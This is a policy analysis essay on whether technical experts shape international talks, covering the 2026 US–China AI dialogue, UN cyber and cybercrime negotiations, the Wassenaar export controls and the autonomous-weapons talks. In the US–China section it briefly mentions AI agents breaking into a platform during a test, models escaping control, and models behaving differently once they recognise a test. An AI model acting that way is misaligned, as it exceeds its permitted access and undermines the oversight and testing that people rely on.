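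Bessent and He met on September 20 at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). ifeng listed trade and rare earths on the agenda alongside AI. China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism and said follow-up work would continue under it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended keeping AI safety apart from bargaining over economic interests, but the governments did close to the opposite by making it an item in a trade negotiation.

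Even so, the New York talks produced more than Geneva had. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent told CNBC the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline, and that he hoped to discuss risks such as out-of-control AI agents and attacks by non-state groups. If the lack of a technical delegation had been the main obstacle in 2024, these talks would probably have drifted into trade and produced nothing on AI. The difference seems to be that both leaders now wanted a result, after a spring and summer of alarming news about AI.

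### A hotline for undefined incidents

Trump and Xi confirmed the agreement at the White House a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' published texts, which are nearly identical, except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text uses "AI". Both announce a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

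The White House did not explain what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state media, suggested a different test in a commentary. It said the November talks should cover cases in which a model escapes or goes out of control, and should settle which cases to report, how fast, what information to share and what happens if a country fails to report. In the commentary, which Wallstreetcn republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a person involved on the Chinese side says that September had been too rushed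 for specifics.

The difference could affect whether one government alerts the other to an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. That was plainly a loss of control, so it would fit Yuyuan Tantian's description. But whether it threatened national security is debatable, and an American official applying that standard might have decided not to call Beijing.

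Engineers could help write the missing definition. They would know how soon a developer can tell an attack from a fault, and which technical details would help the other country protect itself without showing it how to repeat the attack. The channel would also rely on companies for early warnings, even if they never attended the talks. Political leaders would still have to decide how much embarrassing information to share.

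Some of the resistance to anything more ambitious came from the White House's science office. Its director, Michael Kratsios, supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". Involving more of the government's technology officials might therefore not have pushed the talks towards binding rules.

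Specialists at a Brookings event in October also had modest hopes, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and stressed that an official dialogue matters because it shows Beijing's leaders approve. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges could improve safety without binding limits. One problem he mentioned, testing models that behave differently once they recognise a test, would be hard to discuss without people who run such tests. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not the right framework yet, partly because the two countries see the risks differently and negotiators lack the data.

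### Who attended in November?

Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange calls for people who test models, but it is not publicly known whether any took part.

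When a reporter asked in October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, China's Foreign Ministry referred the question to the responsible departments, as Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* reported. A week after Bessent's speech, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of early December, neither government had published a list of delegates for the November dialogue or said whether it had consulted companies or laboratories. It was also unclear from public statements whether officials held a separate session or the leaders' meeting took its place. Before the September talks, the heads of American AI companies had called for the two countries to coordinate on safety standards, but that does not mean anyone asked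 them for advice on the details.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes a familiar disagreement, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for AI to stay under human control. They still agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

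Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. If Beijing cared about AI talks only as a way to loosen those controls, it had good reason to refuse. This counts somewhat against McGuire's reading, although he could fairly reply that China gave up nothing of value. China may also want American chips less than it did in 2024. Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could buy under licence, because China was building its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

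In the same interview, Bessent described an understanding on military AI in two different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. If a general orders an attack using drones that pick their own targets, the attack satisfies the second rule but probably breaks the first. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Either an engineer or a military lawyer would have noticed the difference between the two versions.

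## What happened when UN cyber talks kept companies and researchers out?

Outsiders know little about who attends the US–China talks. The record of UN talks on computer security is much fuller, and includes transcripts and, since 2026, a published account of governments' objections to particular organisations. The UN talks have also run for more than twenty years under several access rules, which allows a comparison of the results.

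### From closed groups to open ones

The talks began in 2004 in a Group of Governmental Experts, the first of six. These groups had a limited number of members, who took part in a personal capacity, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes*. Governments nominated the members, many of them diplomats. Companies, universities and most countries had no seats.

Governments managed to write several fairly technical rules with no outsiders present. The group that reported in 2015 agreed on 11 voluntary norms of state behaviour. Under these norms, states should not deliberately damage one another's critical infrastructure or attack the emergency teams that respond to breaches, and they should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly. Later UN talks have built on the norms, and the Global Mechanism has inherited them.

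The next group broke up in June 2017 without a report. Its members disagreed about how the text should treat self-defence, the laws of war and countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps that a state takes in response to a wrong). The Cuban expert feared that spelling out these rules would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. The American expert concluded that governments refusing to affirm them wanted to act without limits. Network engineers probably could not have resolved this disagreement.

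The General Assembly then set up two parallel bodies. Russia proposed an open-ended working group, which all member states could join, and the United States sponsored a sixth expert group. Both reached consensus in 2021, and a second working group followed.

| Body | Who could take part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group, 2014–15 | 20 experts whom governments nominated | 11 voluntary norms |
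| Expert group, 2016–17 | 25 experts whom governments nominated | No report |
| Expert group, 2019–21 | 25 experts whom governments nominated | Consensus report with detailed advice on each norm |
| First working group, 2019–21 | All states; outside bodies with UN consultative status; informal meetings for others | Consensus report |
| Second working group, 2021–25 | All states; accredited outside bodies | Annual consensus reports; agreement to create the Global Mechanism |

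The closed format produced both the most influential text and the worst failure, two years apart, so the absence of outsiders cannot explain the failure on its own. The two bodies that finished in 2021 come closest to a controlled comparison, because they covered the same subject in the same years. The closed one wrote the more detailed report, but it needed agreement among only 25 members, while the working group needed agreement among all participating states. The difference in detail may therefore have had nothing to do with outsiders.

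### How one government keeps an organisation out

Switzerland has said that Russia's proposal for a working group gave outside organisations access to the UN's cyber talks, but Russia later became the main user of the rule that keeps them out.

In 2022, governments refused 32 organisations that wanted to join the second working group and accepted at least 71, according to SC Media. The 32 included the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which represents more than 150 technology companies, and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a professional association of people who deal with breaches. The 2015 norms protect response teams like theirs. Alexandra Paulus, a researcher whose think tank was also refused, said Russia and Ukraine cast most of the vetoes. Russia mainly objected to American and other Western organisations, and Ukraine to organisations based in Russia or aligned with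 it.

Three years later, as states settled the rules for the Global Mechanism, a coalition of outside organisations asked them to abolish the single-state veto. The coalition's statement, Interface's *UN OEWG* (2025), backed a proposal by Canada and Chile, with support from 41 states, to let states decide by majority vote as a last resort. But the working group decided by consensus, so the governments that used the veto could also block its removal. States also dropped an earlier idea of letting a contested organisation attend silently while the chair consulted the objector. But they agreed that the chair would tell all states about each objection, and the chair later put this information on the UN website.

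The new procedure had its first run in 2026. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a transcript of the July meeting, contains the timetable as the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, described it:

1. Organisations applied between 7 and 30 April, and the secretariat sent their applications to all member states.
2. Any state could object in writing until noon on 20 May. If nobody did, the application counted as approved.
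3. On 1 June, López sent member states the information she had received about the objections.
4. López contacted the eight objecting states, asked about their concerns and invited them to talk to the organisations.
5. On 20 July, López told the plenary that the eight had reaffirmed their positions. Nobody who had met an objection got in.

Organisations had no formal way to appeal against an objection. The timing also hurt applicants, because the three months allowed for consultations would have run to about the end of August, after the plenary opened on 20 July. The coalition had warned of this problem in 2025. It had also predicted that the consultations were "highly unlikely" to change anything, and in this first round they did not.

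### Fifty organisations, out of 92 or 70

Joyce Hakmeh and Lea Kaspar (2026) report in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* that 92 organisations applied and 50 were blocked, 43 of them by Russia. Both have a stake in the issue because, as they disclose, they belong to organisations that were blocked. NAIIS (2026), a Russian information-security association that won accreditation, puts the number of applicants at 70, citing the secretariat.

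In the UN transcript, the Netherlands and Chile spoke of 92 applicants, while the European Union spoke of 70 "that applied within the procedure". No delegation explained the difference. Most likely, 92 includes organisations with consultative status, while 70 covers only those that needed accreditation under the non-objection rule. López said the secretariat had circulated requests from both kinds of organisation, but he gave no total.

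Blocked organisations made up 54 percent of the total if it was 92 and 71 percent if it was 70. The difference between the totals probably also explains why Britain accused Russia of objecting to more than half of the applicants while Switzerland said almost half, since Russia's 43 objections are 61 percent of 70 and 47 percent of 92. With either total, governments kept out a larger share than in 2022, when they refused about three organisations in ten.

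Hakmeh and Kaspar describe a list that includes think tanks, universities, security companies and civil society groups. The excluded organisations that delegates named in July mostly specialised in law and policy, such as the EU Institute for Security Studies, a centre for cyber law at the University of Łódź in Poland, and the Estonia-based Cyber Law International. Their exclusion deprives the talks of legal and policy expertise more than engineering expertise. According to Britain, six of the organisations Russia blocked had taken part in the previous working group.

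### The objecting governments' case

Russia told the meeting that states have "every right to refuse" accreditation, and the rules allow this. It explained its objections only as a group. The rules require outsiders to stay apolitical, and Russia said the organisations it had refused practised "unfounded political attribution of computer attacks" or spread propaganda. Attribution means publicly naming whoever was behind an attack. In Russia's view, states negotiate and decide, and outsiders' role "must be purely technical and advisory".

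Russia's argument has some merit, because a company that has accused Russian intelligence of breaking into a ministry is not a neutral adviser on how states should behave. But working out who carried out an attack is a large part of what threat researchers do, so Russia's test would exclude many of the people who know most about real attacks. Poland replied that the Łódź centre does no such work. Russia did not give its reasons for each objection, so other governments could not check whether each organisation had failed the test.

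China supported outside participation "in principle" and said that the dispute was about whether organisations should follow agreed procedures. In the afternoon session, it added that governments impressed by an organisation's experiences could take them home and "make them your national practice", and that interested countries could meet such groups in another conference room. China argued that a global rule matters only if every country accepts it, so the talks should protect consensus above all. Nicaragua doubted that organisations which campaign against particular states could contribute impartially.

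Russia also complained that accreditation was selective, because other governments had refused Russian organisations it believed met the criteria. Russia was not responsible for at least seven of the 50 exclusions. The EU had objected to Positive Technologies, a Russian cybersecurity company. Speaking for the EU, Estonia said this was because the company's group was under EU sanctions, held a licence administered by the FSB, Russia's security service, and supported government clients including the FSB.

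The EU made only one objection and published its reasons. Still, it turned away a company with plenty of technical knowledge because of the company's ties to a hostile government. A Russian diplomat could make much the same objection to a Western firm that works for Western intelligence agencies. The American delegate said that Washington had objected to nobody, but also praised the "private, Western companies" that created cyberspace and "champion freedom of expression". Governments that already regard these companies as political actors will have taken that praise as confirmation.

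### Did the blocking make the agreements worse?

The exclusions of 2022 did not prevent an agreement. The second working group adopted its final report by consensus on July 11, 2025, after four years of effort by Meyer's (2026) count in *Global Cyber Security*. The report might have been better if FIRST and the Tech Accord had attended the formal sessions, but there is no such version to compare it with. One outside researcher quoted by SC Media called the UN's earlier cyber texts "fairly conservative consensus agreements", a description that fits the texts from both closed and open groups.

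The coalition's 2025 statement listed what its members had contributed. FIRST had run simulated breaches for diplomats on a fellowship programme and maintains a database of emergency contacts. CREST, which sets standards for security companies, had helped countries including Ghana, Kenya and Vietnam build up their own security industries. The CyberPeace Institute tracked attacks on vulnerable sectors and linked them to the UN norms. Interface, a Berlin think tank, had written guidance on the norms about supply chains and software flaws.

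Nearly all of this is training, data or advice on carrying out norms that already existed. The list has no example of states correcting a draft after an outsider found a technical mistake in it, though such cases may exist. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) describes outsiders' influence on the working groups as "real but invisible", because it depended on personal relationships that nobody could evaluate. EU Cyber Direct belongs to the EU Institute for Security Studies, one of the blocked organisations, so it has a reason to think the influence was real. As a remedy, it proposes that delegations put specific questions to outsiders while a text is still in draft, and record in their statements and reports where they used the answers. Those records would help to show whether the influence was real.

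Keeping outsiders out of the plenary does less damage than Canada suggested if they help mostly with implementation. Canada listed training, simulations and threat assessments among the things that vetoes put at risk, but FIRST can train diplomats without UN accreditation. Accreditation also brings fewer privileges than the dispute might suggest. According to Interface, the dedicated session for outsiders lets each speak only once during the week, often on a topic chosen in advance.

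The excluded organisations reply that advice is much less relevant after states have finished negotiating. Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), which Microsoft and FIRST signed, makes this argument and adds that the plenaries set the direction of policy. This is plausible, especially for rules that companies will have to carry out. A software company can warn states before a text is final that it cannot fix every reported flaw within a given number of days. If it raises the problem only afterwards, states need a new consensus to change the text. The Global Mechanism has not yet agreed on any such rule, so the claim remains untested.

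The most convincing complaints came from small states. Kiribati's delegate said outside technical partners had helped to build its national strategy, legal framework and operational capabilities, and that "we do not have deep benches of in-house expertise". New Zealand, though much richer, said its size and distance from other countries also limit its access to specialists. Oman pointed out that private organisations have information about threats that governments lack. These statements support the idea that exclusion hurts poorly staffed governments most, and they are more direct evidence than the African climate negotiators' use of AI. But they show only that these governments want the help, since none of the three pointed to a decision that had gone wrong without it.

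### What the July 2026 session achieved

At the five-day session, states adopted an agenda for the 2026 and 2027 plenaries, which they had failed to do in March. They discussed threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for weaker countries, but agreed on no new norms. Russia repeated its call for legally binding agreements and offered a plan for cyber exercises under UN auspices, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Accredited outsiders had their own dialogue with states on the third day.

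Delegates spent much of the first day on procedure. López had appointed four diplomats, from Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands, to run the two thematic groups. Russia, China, Iran and five other governments objected, arguing that the choice required consensus. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that they had been making similar arguments since the organisational session in March, when Russia began by disputing how López had been nominated. Old disagreements about binding law and the chair's powers were enough to slow the talks, regardless of who attended.

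Blocking outsiders nevertheless took up time and damaged goodwill among the states themselves, even if it had no effect on their technical understanding. About thirty delegations used their first speeches in the new body to discuss who should be allowed to attend, and several accused Russia of acting in bad faith or breaking the spirit of the 2025 agreement.

Technical knowledge may matter more as the agenda moves towards AI. Delegations from France, Japan, Brazil and elsewhere warned that AI speeds up attacks, finds vulnerabilities automatically and lets less skilled attackers do more, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026). EU Cyber Direct notes that the previous working group had no mandate to deal with AI. Diplomats can understand a norm against attacking hospitals without knowing how the attacks work, but it is harder for them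 to decide without technical help what governments should tell one another about a model that finds flaws faster than companies can fix them.

### Who can attend the thematic groups?

The two thematic groups will first meet on 7–11 December 2026. One will discuss new threats to critical infrastructure, and the other will discuss the basic capacities countries need to protect it. Experts from a pool that states nominate are supposed to brief the groups, and delegates can take part remotely, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). This could give engineers a better chance to contribute than the plenary, where outsiders mostly read out short statements.

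States disagree about whether the July objections apply to the thematic groups. Canada, Britain, Australia and many others say they do not, because the groups are informal and the accreditation rules mention only plenaries and review conferences. Britain cited a precedent from May 2024, when unaccredited organisations attended and spoke at an informal meeting of the previous working group. China, Iran, Cuba and Russia want the same rules at every meeting. China warned that states would have less confidence in the groups' conclusions if the groups used different procedures, and that the groups could become little more than a "workshop".

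The mandate provides for outside experts but does not define how informal the meetings are, so each side can cite it to support its reading. What happens in December is likely to guide later meetings until the first review conference in 2030.

The outcome matters most to specialists whose employers are on the blocked list. Under Britain's interpretation, a security researcher from one of the 50 organisations could attend the group on threats and answer delegates' questions. Russia's interpretation would admit only invited speakers from accredited organisations, and every state would have to approve the briefing. Even if a government nominated the same researcher to the pool of experts, a single objection could keep him or her out.

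## Have rules written without engineers misfired?

The organisations that states blocked from the UN's cyber security talks could not cite a draft that states had corrected after an outsider found a mistake. Two other agreements can be examined more closely because several versions of their text are public. In 2013, an export-control group adopted a rule against spyware that also covered ordinary security research, and the group corrected the rule four years later. In 2024, the UN adopted a cybercrime treaty after researchers had warned negotiators, article by article, about a similar problem.

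### What the 2013 export controls covered

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2013, 42 since India joined) that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive civilian technology whose export should need a licence. They change the lists by consensus each December, and each government then writes the changes into its own law.

In December 2013, the members added equipment for monitoring internet traffic, along with tools and know-how for "intrusion software", meaning programs that break into computers and phones. They mainly wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to governments that would use it against dissidents. The controls had some effect on the intended targets. Just Security reported that VUPEN, a company that sold ways of exploiting unknown software flaws, responded by selling only to approved government agencies in approved countries.

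The definition, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) reproduces, had two parts. The software had to avoid detection by monitoring tools such as antivirus programs, or defeat a device's "protective countermeasures". It also had to extract or change data, or modify a program's "standard execution path" to make it run instructions from outside.

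Spyware fits this definition, but so can a proof of concept, a short program that a researcher writes to show that a flaw is real. The members controlled the tools used to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not the software itself. They also controlled the "technology" required to develop such software, a term that in export law includes technical information. A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's router and emailed the company an explanation of how to exploit it could have needed an export licence. So could a team that investigated a breach and told colleagues abroad how the attacker's program had got past the defences.

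The drafters clearly had some technical advice. They exempted debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, which programmers use to examine software, and their notes mention specific defences such as sandboxing. But they seem to have overlooked that defenders routinely send one another attack methods across borders. The people missing from the drafting were therefore probably those who find and report flaws, not engineers in general.

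### The US draft rule of 2015

The EU adopted the controls in October 2014, according to Export Law Blog's *BIS Finally Releases Proposed Cybersecurity Rules* (2015). In the United States, the Bureau did not publish a draft until May 2015, when it gave the public two months to comment.

The Bureau proposed requiring a licence for exports to every country but Canada, with almost no exceptions beyond exports for the US government. It would normally refuse a licence for products that supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about. Applicants might have to hand over source code. The Bureau also said controlled technology would include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". US export rules generally do not cover published information, so a researcher might have needed a licence to tell a foreign manufacturer about a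 flaw privately, but not to publish it where criminals could read it.

The Bureau admitted it did not know what impact the rule would have, and asked companies whether it would harm their "legitimate vulnerability research". Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) describes a "deluge" of comments from industry and civil society, many of them warning that the rule would discourage such research worldwide. Symantec, FireEye and other security companies said the definition covered legitimate products that alter a system's code to protect it, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. The Commerce Department, the Bureau's parent agency, withdrew the draft.

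The companies also wanted to protect their foreign sales, and some of their objections were to terms the United States had added. The policy on zero-day exploits, for example, came from the Bureau's licensing plan, not the Wassenaar definition. But Lawfare reports that companies also objected to the Wassenaar wording, which the United States could not change alone.

### Researchers join the US delegation

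American officials took the problem back to the other members and brought in outside specialists. One was Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security and co-author of international standards on reporting software flaws. She joined the US team that renegotiated the text, and wrote in The Hill that the group wanted to prevent "unintended consequences", especially any that would disrupt internet defences. The software industry association BSA (2017) welcomed the US decision to put the controls on the agenda for the 2017 round.

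The members agreed on changes in December 2017, after talks that moved at a "glacial pace", according to The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017). The table compares the 2013 wording with the version the United States eventually put into its own rules, which Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* summarises.

| Controlled item | 2013 wording | Amended wording |
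|---|---|---|
| Tools for using intrusion software | Tools for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with, intrusion software" | Tools for its "generation, command and control, or delivery" |
| Know-how | "technology required for the development of intrusion software" | The same, except when exported for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" |

The exemptions in the second row solved the problem of the email to the German company. The first change matters because defenders who study an attacker's program may have to communicate with it but have less reason to command it. The members did not rewrite the definition of intrusion software, and testing tools can still fall under the controls. The later US rule deals with this by broadly authorising exports for legitimate security work.

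Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, told CyberScoop that industry and the research community had helped clarify the controls. Joyce had reason to be generous to the government's partners, but the order of events supports his claim. Specialists identified a mistake, one of them joined a delegation, and the states then exempted the activities the specialists had said were at risk.

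The case also supports the blocked organisations' argument that advice is worth less after states have agreed on a text. Two and a half years passed between the US draft and the amendment, because every member had to accept the new wording. It is harder to say how much damage the original wording did in the meantime, because the United States never applied it and, according to Covington, commenters illustrated their objections with hypothetical scenarios.

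### Objections to the UN cybercrime treaty

The UN Convention against Cybercrime requires its parties to criminalize hacking, online fraud and several other acts, and to help one another collect electronic evidence. Russia first proposed such a treaty. An ad hoc committee of states negotiated the convention, and the General Assembly adopted it by consensus on December 24, 2024.

Companies, researchers and civil society took part throughout, including the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, the industry group that states had kept out of the separate talks on state behaviour. Global Partners Digital's *Joint Civil Society Statement on the Draft Rules of Procedure* (2026) praises the committee's "inclusive and transparent engagement", although its signatories have many complaints about what came afterwards.

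The most detailed technical criticism came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group accredited to the talks. It submitted a statement on behalf of 124 signatories, including Moussouris and many academic computer scientists. The table compares the main objections from companies and civil society with the final text, as reproduced in the Council of the EU's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025).

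| What critics wanted | What the final text contains | Did states accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking should be a crime only if the person means to do harm | Entering a system "intentionally" and "without right" is enough; a state "may require" dishonest intent | No |
| Hacking should be a crime only if the person gets past effective security measures | Each state can choose whether to require this | No |
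| An exemption for good-faith security research | An optional clause "recognizing the contributions" of researchers | Only in part |
| Cooperation between police forces only on crimes the treaty defines | States can also share evidence on any crime punishable by at least four years in prison | No |
| Stronger protection of human rights | An article against using the treaty to suppress rights, but not all the safeguards that critics wanted | Only in part |
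| A short list of crimes | Mainly hacking, fraud and sexual offences | Largely |

The last row shows the critics' biggest success, but they share the credit with governments. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* describes how Russia also wanted the treaty to cover "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities". Many Western governments opposed such a broad treaty for their own reasons, so they would probably have narrowed it even without any companies at the talks.

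The first row matters most to researchers. "Intentionally" means only that a person meant to enter the system. Suppose a customer of an online shop changes a number in a web address, sees another customer's order, and reports the fault the same day. A state could treat the access as a crime under the treaty, because the customer meant to look and had no permission. The United Nations' *Further revised draft text of the convention* (2024) shows that negotiators had provisionally agreed on the main paragraph about illegal access by February 2024, and its wording is the same in the final version.

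A separate article protects people who make or possess hacking tools for purposes such as "authorized testing". EFF's signatories pointed out that researchers often cannot get authorisation in advance, because they do not know which flaws they will find. If unauthorised testing counts as illegal access, the exception for tools may not help them.

### How the clause on researchers changed

ICC's *AHC 6th to 7th drafts compared* (2024) shows that the 2023 drafts did not mention security researchers in their list of preventive measures. The February 2024 draft added "Recognizing the contributions of the legitimate activities of security researchers" to the list. The clause applied only to work "intended solely" to improve the security of products, services and customers within the country concerned.

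In the final text, states weakened the clause further by recognising the researchers' work only "to the extent permitted and subject to the conditions prescribed by domestic law". A government that bans unauthorised testing can therefore keep its ban and still comply. The list is also optional, since it sets out what preventive measures "may include".

The clause may have been a response to researchers' complaints about missing protections, but the drafts do not record who proposed it. If so, states acknowledged the problem without accepting the researchers' remedy. In 2024, before the last round of talks, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord wrote in *Tech Accord urges changes in flawed final draft of UN Cybercrime Convention* that the May draft was a "substantial improvement" on the first but still had "a worrying lack of safeguards for security researchers and tech workers".

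Some governments evidently understood the warning and knew that the danger remained, but decided that the treaty was acceptable anyway. The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of governments that promotes human rights online. Its *Joint Statement on the Adoption of the UN Convention Against Cybercrime* (2025) threatens to hold states accountable if they use the treaty against "good-faith cybersecurity researchers" or companies' employees.

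They may have had good reasons. EFF's signatories acknowledged that the main crimes closely resembled those in the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention, so many governments had worked with similar wording for years. A prosecutor might also worry that intruders would claim to be researchers if the law required proof of malice. The signatories argued that a new treaty should draw on measures several countries had since passed to protect researchers.

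### Signatures, ratifications and a possible protocol

The treaty opened for signature at a conference in Hanoi on October 25, 2025, where 72 countries signed it. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed by December 4, 2026, but only three had ratified. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Australia, Canada and Britain have signed, but the United States has not. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime says the treaty will remain open for signature until December 31.

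The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three ratifications, by Qatar in February 2026 and by Azerbaijan and Vietnam in April. Azerbaijan declared that it would treat illegal access as a crime only if the person bypassed security measures with dishonest or criminal intent. The researchers had asked for the treaty to require something close to this of every country. They will therefore have to check each country's law, which is awkward because their work often crosses borders.

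Large technology companies were mostly absent from the treaty signing in Hanoi, according to Ian Tennant of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. Their absence did not stop governments from signing. It is unclear whether it affects industry support for the treaty, because the treaty is not yet in force and no company has had to carry out a request under it.

Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that states failed in January 2026 to agree on how non-state participants could take part in the conference that will oversee the treaty. Under one draft rule, a single objection would send an organisation's application to the whole conference. Groups that attended the negotiations could therefore have less access when states decide how to apply the treaty.

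A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol to the treaty. China wants to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI, and Russia has proposed offences that include the criminal use of AI. The EU wants evidence of gaps in existing law first. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the treaty can already apply to crimes committed with AI.

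### Comparing the two cases

The Wassenaar case supports the claim that negotiators make mistakes when they lack technical knowledge. No member is known to have wanted to stop researchers from reporting flaws. Once specialists explained the problem, the members agreed to fix it, though any of them, including Russia, could have blocked the change.

Researchers told negotiators in the cybercrime talks which articles were a problem and proposed remedies, but states kept the wording on illegal access. More experts would probably not have changed this, since some governments accepted the text despite understanding the objection, and others may have wanted the freedom to prosecute.

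The experts also had different roles in the two negotiations. Moussouris worked inside the delegation of a powerful government that wanted the same change she did. EFF and the Tech Accord were observers and needed a state to take up their proposals and persuade the others. The researchers might have done better at the UN if several governments had put them in their delegations and refused to accept the treaty without an exemption. The Wassenaar members were also a smaller group of exporting states making a narrow correction, while nearly every country was negotiating the criminal law treaty. With so many differences, two cases cannot show how much the experts' access mattered.

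The two cases also don't establish how often closed talks produce bad rules, since both are well known because experts complained loudly about the wording. Closed talks that produce sensible rules, such as the 2015 norms on state behaviour in cyberspace, attract less attention. There is also no version of the cybercrime treaty that states wrote without outsiders to compare with the one they adopted, and such a version might have been worse.

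## Did open participation help the talks on autonomous weapons and military AI?

Security researchers spent a few years as observers at the cybercrime talks and lost the argument that mattered most to them. Outside experts have had much longer to influence the talks on autonomous weapons. Campaigners, lawyers and roboticists have spoken at CCW meetings since 2014, with interruptions, and the UN has since opened other meetings on military AI to companies as well. There is still no agreement, which suggests that access for experts is not enough to produce one.

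### Who took part in the CCW talks

Human Rights Watch and several other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. That November, the CCW's parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and they first met to do so in May 2014. The campaign was not solely responsible, because Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, had also called for a moratorium on the weapons in 2013. By 2025 the coalition had more than 270 member organisations in 70 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025). The Red Cross has also taken part, mainly through its legal advisers.

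Two roboticists, Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey, debated at the 2014 meeting. Arkin thought robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do. Sharkey doubted that machines could reliably tell fighters from civilians. He chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars that had helped found the campaign. Diplomats therefore had conflicting technical advice from the start.

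Few companies have taken part in the talks. In 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies wrote to the CCW's parties about the danger of an arms race and offered their engineers' technical advice, but their companies did not go on to participate regularly. AI companies do sometimes speak at the UN. For example, co-founders of Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Security Council in September 2026.

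Human Rights Watch, which has followed the talks throughout, thinks the CCW has focused too narrowly on military, legal and technological questions. It prefers the General Assembly partly because states there can give more attention to human rights and ethics.

### What the scientists asked for

The best-known intervention by scientists came in July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers eventually signed it, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

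They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the campaign. Article 36, a British disarmament group, had introduced it in 2013. Roughly, it means that a person must have enough information, time and authority to make a real decision about an attack, rather than just approve whatever the computer suggests. Many governments could accept the phrase because nobody had to settle what "meaningful" required. If an officer had 20 seconds to approve each target on a list drawn up by software, some governments would say that the officer controlled the attack, and others would not.

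The United States resisted the phrase "meaningful human control". Since 2012, Pentagon policy has instead called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The guiding principles that the CCW's parties endorsed in 2019 mention human responsibility and "human-machine interaction", but not meaningful human control. In 2024 and 2025, the expert group's chair tried "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a compromise in the rolling text. The campaigners had put human control on the agenda and given diplomats a term for it, but governments changed the wording before it got into a draft.

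ICRAC gave more specific advice at General Assembly consultations in May 2025. Peter Asaro, delivering its *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), told governments that nobody yet has adequate methods for showing that the AI in these weapons meets its specification and works in the conditions where soldiers will use it. Good training data from war zones is scarce. The software also needs frequent updates, and each substantial update can break something that used to work, so testing has to start again.

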